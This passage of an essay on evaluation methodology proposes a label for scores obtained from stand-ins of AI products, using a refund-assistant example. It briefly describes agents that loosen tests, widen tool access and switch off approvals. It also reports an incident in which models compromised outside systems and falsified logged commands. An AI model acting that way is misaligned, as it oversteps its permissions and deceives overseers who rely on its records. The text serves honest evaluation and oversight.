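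Rollout cards would be particularly useful for a stand-in because they let others compare it with the shipped system later. If the refund evaluator published every request along with her stand-in's decision, the shop could run its own assistant on the same requests and count the disagreements. It could do this long after the evaluation if it had kept the old version of the assistant.

Gertler and colleagues propose five records: what ships, which parts may change, the configuration when a run starts, important changes during the run, and the configuration and outcome when it ends. The records made during a run matter because some agents can edit their own harness. An agent might loosen a test, then give a tool wider access, then switch off the approval that the tool needed. A snapshot at release would include none of these changes.

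Of the five formats, only this one has separate records for the system that ships and the system that runs in the test. If the shop tested its own assistant with the account limit switched off, the release record would include the limit and the run-start record would show it disabled. An outsider who wrote her own stand-in can fill in the run-start record, but only the shop can supply the release record to compare it with.

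| Format | What a reader could learn about a substitution |
|---|---|
| CASCADE checklist (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş) | Whether a component tested alone matches the one in the full system |
| Harness Card (Zhang and colleagues) | The settings of the harness that ran |
| HarnessCard (He and colleagues) | The settings of the harness that ran, and how many times it ran |
| Rollout cards (Masters and colleagues) | Each decision the stand-in made, for later comparison with the product |
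| Five-record specification (Gertler and colleagues) | Differences between the shipped and tested configurations, if both records exist |

### What a complete harness record leaves out

Even if the refund evaluator fills in a Harness Card for her stand-in correctly, a reader who doesn't know the shop won't notice anything missing from it. Under context, she writes that the stand-in receives the customer's message and the order record and keeps no memory of earlier requests. Under governance, she writes that it refers doubtful claims and sets no limit on payments. The lack of memory matters only because the shop's assistant checks how much the customer has already received, and the card has no field for describing that assistant.

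If the shop published its own card, the reader could compare the two cards and list the differences, but not tell how often those differences change a decision. A missing account limit might affect one claim in 50 or one in 5,000, depending on how many customers ask for a second refund.

Two systems can also have matching entries and still make different decisions. CASCADE's two rule components had the same interface and applied the same decision rule to their own scores, so one description could have fitted both, but they disagreed on at least 1,491 of 5,000 records. The CASCADE checklist requires a record-by-record comparison between a system's own components, but none of the five formats has a field for the disagreement rate between a stand-in and a product.

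### What official texts require

The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty. As Gertler and colleagues summarise it, Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, including how the components fit together, how the provider validated and tested the system, and which changes it planned in advance. Article 12 requires such systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These duties apply to the provider, not to an outsider who publishes a score, and only from the date when the Act's high-risk rules apply to the system.

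A provider that tested a simplified version of its own high-risk system would therefore have to describe the test. But Gertler and colleagues found no law that requires a standard way to record the harness, so two providers could describe the same substitution in ways that readers can't compare. The EU's separate code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and applies to the companies that develop the underlying models, so it wouldn't bind the shop or its evaluator.

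NIST, the US standards agency, announced draft guidance, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyze and report results. It is voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems.

International guidance only partly covers how to label a stand-in. A practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover interpreting results or evaluating agents. It refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft, for the design of agent scaffolds. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to reproduce a system's tools, guardrails, filters and memory in the test environment. This is good advice, but an evaluator who can't follow it still has to explain what she ran instead. Singapore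 AISI also says the field still needs shared reporting standards.

Gertler and colleagues expect most pressure for harness disclosure to come from leaderboards that require it for entry and large buyers that require it for purchase. Both could also require labels on stand-ins. Readers may get better labels sooner this way, because leaderboards and buyers can refuse a badly labelled score.

### A label with six fields

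The label needs to state what ran, which shipped version it represents, how the two differ, how often they disagreed, and which claims the result does and doesn't support.

Suppose the evaluator tests the more complete version of her refund stand-in on 5,000 past requests. Experienced staff have agreed on the right decision for each, and the stand-in matches them on 90%. The shop lets her send 300 of those requests, chosen at random, to its own assistant, and the two versions disagree on 12. She could fill in the label like this:

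| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What ran | Refund stand-in R1, with the evaluator's own lightweight scoring model, both return windows, and three outcomes: pay, refer or deny |
| Shipped version it represents | The shop's refund assistant as of 2 March 2026 |
| Deviations and expected direction | No account limit or record of earlier refunds: more payments. A different scoring model: direction unknown. No staff to rule on referred claims: effect on final outcomes unknown. |
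| Measured disagreement | 12 of 300 random requests, or 4.0% (95% interval: 2.3% to 6.9%) |
| Claims supported | R1 matched the staff on 90% of 5,000 requests. The shop's assistant would have matched them on about 83% to 97%. |
| Claims not supported | How often the assistant catches fraud, what happens to customers after a referral, why it refused a particular claim, or how later versions behave |

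The range for the shop's assistant is the stand-in's score plus or minus 6.9 points, the top of the disagreement interval. The range is wide, but the evidence supports it as a claim about the product.

The expected direction has to refer to a specific outcome, here the number of payments. The evaluator should write it down before comparing the two versions, so that the comparison can test it. In the 300 shared requests, the stand-in made seven payments that the shop didn't, as predicted, but withheld five that the shop made. The totals alone, 203 for the stand-in and 201 for the shop, would not have shown either difference.

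A comparison can also reveal a deviation the evaluator didn't know about. If one of the 12 disagreements shows that only the shop counts day 60 as inside the return window, she should add that to the list and note that she found it afterwards.

When the evaluator has no access to the product, the disagreement field should read "not measured". Readers might think she forgot to report the figure if the field were empty, or assume she had checked if it were left out. The label for the original $50 rule would state that the rule represents no particular version of the shop's assistant, because the evaluator never saw one, and that its disagreement with the assistant is not measured. It would also state that the results support claims about the rule's own score and about what a refund rule of that kind can do, but no estimate of how often the shop refuses customers.

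### Keeping the label accurate

The label describes a dated version of the product, so its entries remain true of that version after the product changes. Products change often, and Claude Code, for example, went through five configurations in less than seven weeks. The date lets readers see how old the comparison is and ask whether the product has changed since. If the evaluator keeps testing the shop's assistant, she can add each new disagreement rate with its date instead of replacing the old one.

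A label can also be wrong from the start, because people often describe the system they meant to run, as happened with CASCADE. The evaluator should therefore fill in "what ran" from the configuration and logs of the actual run. Gertler and colleagues recommend generating harness descriptions automatically from the configuration where possible, because a document maintained separately is soon out of date.

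Logs need protection if the system under test can interfere with them. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models compromised outside systems. The investigators found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made some recorded commands differ from the ones they executed, though always on a small scale. Gertler and colleagues advise developers to store records of changes where the agent can't edit them, and to compare them with independent observations of the configuration. The refund stand-in can't rewrite its logs, so an ordinary mistake, such as archiving the wrong version of the code, is the more likely problem.

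### Trade secrets and effort

If a vendor objects that a list of deviations would reveal how its product works, the label can leave out exact figures. The shop has good reason to keep its account limit private, since a fraudster who knew it could stay just below it. The label "No limit on repeat refunds" shows readers what is missing and which way the error probably runs, without mentioning $100 or 90 days. The disagreement rate reveals even less about the rules.

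The existing formats make similar allowances. He et al. accept a more general description of a proprietary harness if the authors say what they have withheld. Masters et al. let authors redact records, restrict access to them or publish only a summary, as long as the card gives the reason for each omission.

Withholding details makes a label harder to check. Gertler and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of each private file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An authorised auditor can then confirm that the file they inspect is the one the evaluator used. This works only if someone keeps the file, and it won't help ordinary readers judge whether the description was fair.

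The other common objection is that evaluators already have too many forms to complete. The full specification from Gertler and colleagues has 15 mandatory fields. In their example entry, Claude Code produces none of the three records required for each run, so a developer would have to build them. The label is much shorter, and an evaluator who wrote a stand-in already knows most of what goes in it. Measuring disagreement can take a lot of work, but she can state on the label that she hasn't done it. If a full harness record exists, she can link to it from the "what ran" field.

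Writing "not measured" beside an impressive score makes the result less impressive, and evaluators may mind this more than the paperwork. This is a reason for leaderboards to require the field from everyone. If it is optional, evaluators who admit they didn't measure something will look less reliable than those who leave the field out.

### Where the label belongs

Readers often see a number without its context. While reviewing other defences against prompt injection, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found a paper whose abstract claimed to cut successful attacks by up to 94%. The paper's table gave average reductions of 37.2%, 47.5% and 51.3% for its three measures. The maximum and the averages can both be correct, but someone who read only the abstract would expect far more protection than the measures usually gave.

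Corrections can get separated from numbers too. An early version of another paper listed 91.3%, 97.3% and 95.0% as false-positive rates, which would mean the defence blocked almost every harmless request. The figures were actually the shares of harmless requests it let through, and a later version fixed the mistake. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş warn that people can keep citing a number after its authors have withdrawn it, unless they also cite the version it came from.

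A limitation in the last section of a paper is therefore easy to lose. The full label can go beside the main results, but a short form should appear wherever the score does:

- The title should contain "stand-in", "simplified" or a similar word if the main result comes from one.
- The abstract should give the score, the most important deviation and the disagreement rate in the same sentence or the next.
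- Each table row should name what ran.
- Each figure caption should repeat that name, because people copy figures without the text.

The label in the results table matters most, because other authors copy rows into their own comparisons. A row should carry a product's name only if the evaluator ran the product itself. If the evaluator ran the product's model in other software, the row should name the model and that software.

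| What ran | Misleading row name | Better row name |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's copy of the refund assistant | Shop refund assistant | Refund stand-in R1 |
| The shop's model in a generic loop | Shop refund assistant | Shop's model in ReAct |
| Memories saved by ChatGPT, all passed to a model chosen by the Mem0 team | OpenAI | ChatGPT's saved memories, with the Mem0 team's answering model |
| CASCADE's rule engine by itself | CASCADE | Standalone rule engine |

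In the last row, the label "CASCADE's first stage" would have been wrong, because the full pipeline used a different rule component. The audit's overview table puts the false-positive rates of the engine and the pipeline in a single row named CASCADE, with a footnote explaining which is which. Two rows would be safer, since someone copying the row could easily leave out the footnote.

The same rule applies to sentences. A summary of the refund evaluation might read:

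> The shop's refund assistant decides 90% of claims correctly.

The evaluator never measured that. A correct version is longer, but it still fits in an abstract:

> A simplified stand-in for the shop's refund assistant, without the assistant's limit on repeat refunds, decided 90% of 5,000 past claims correctly. Its decisions differed from the assistant's on 12 of 300 claims (4.0%; 95% interval 2.3% to 6.9%).

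A headline with room for only one number can still be accurate if it names the stand-in, as in "Refund stand-in gets 90% of claims right." The headline "Shop gets 90% of refunds right" saves little space and makes a claim about the shop's own system, which the evaluator tried on only 300 of the 5,000 requests.
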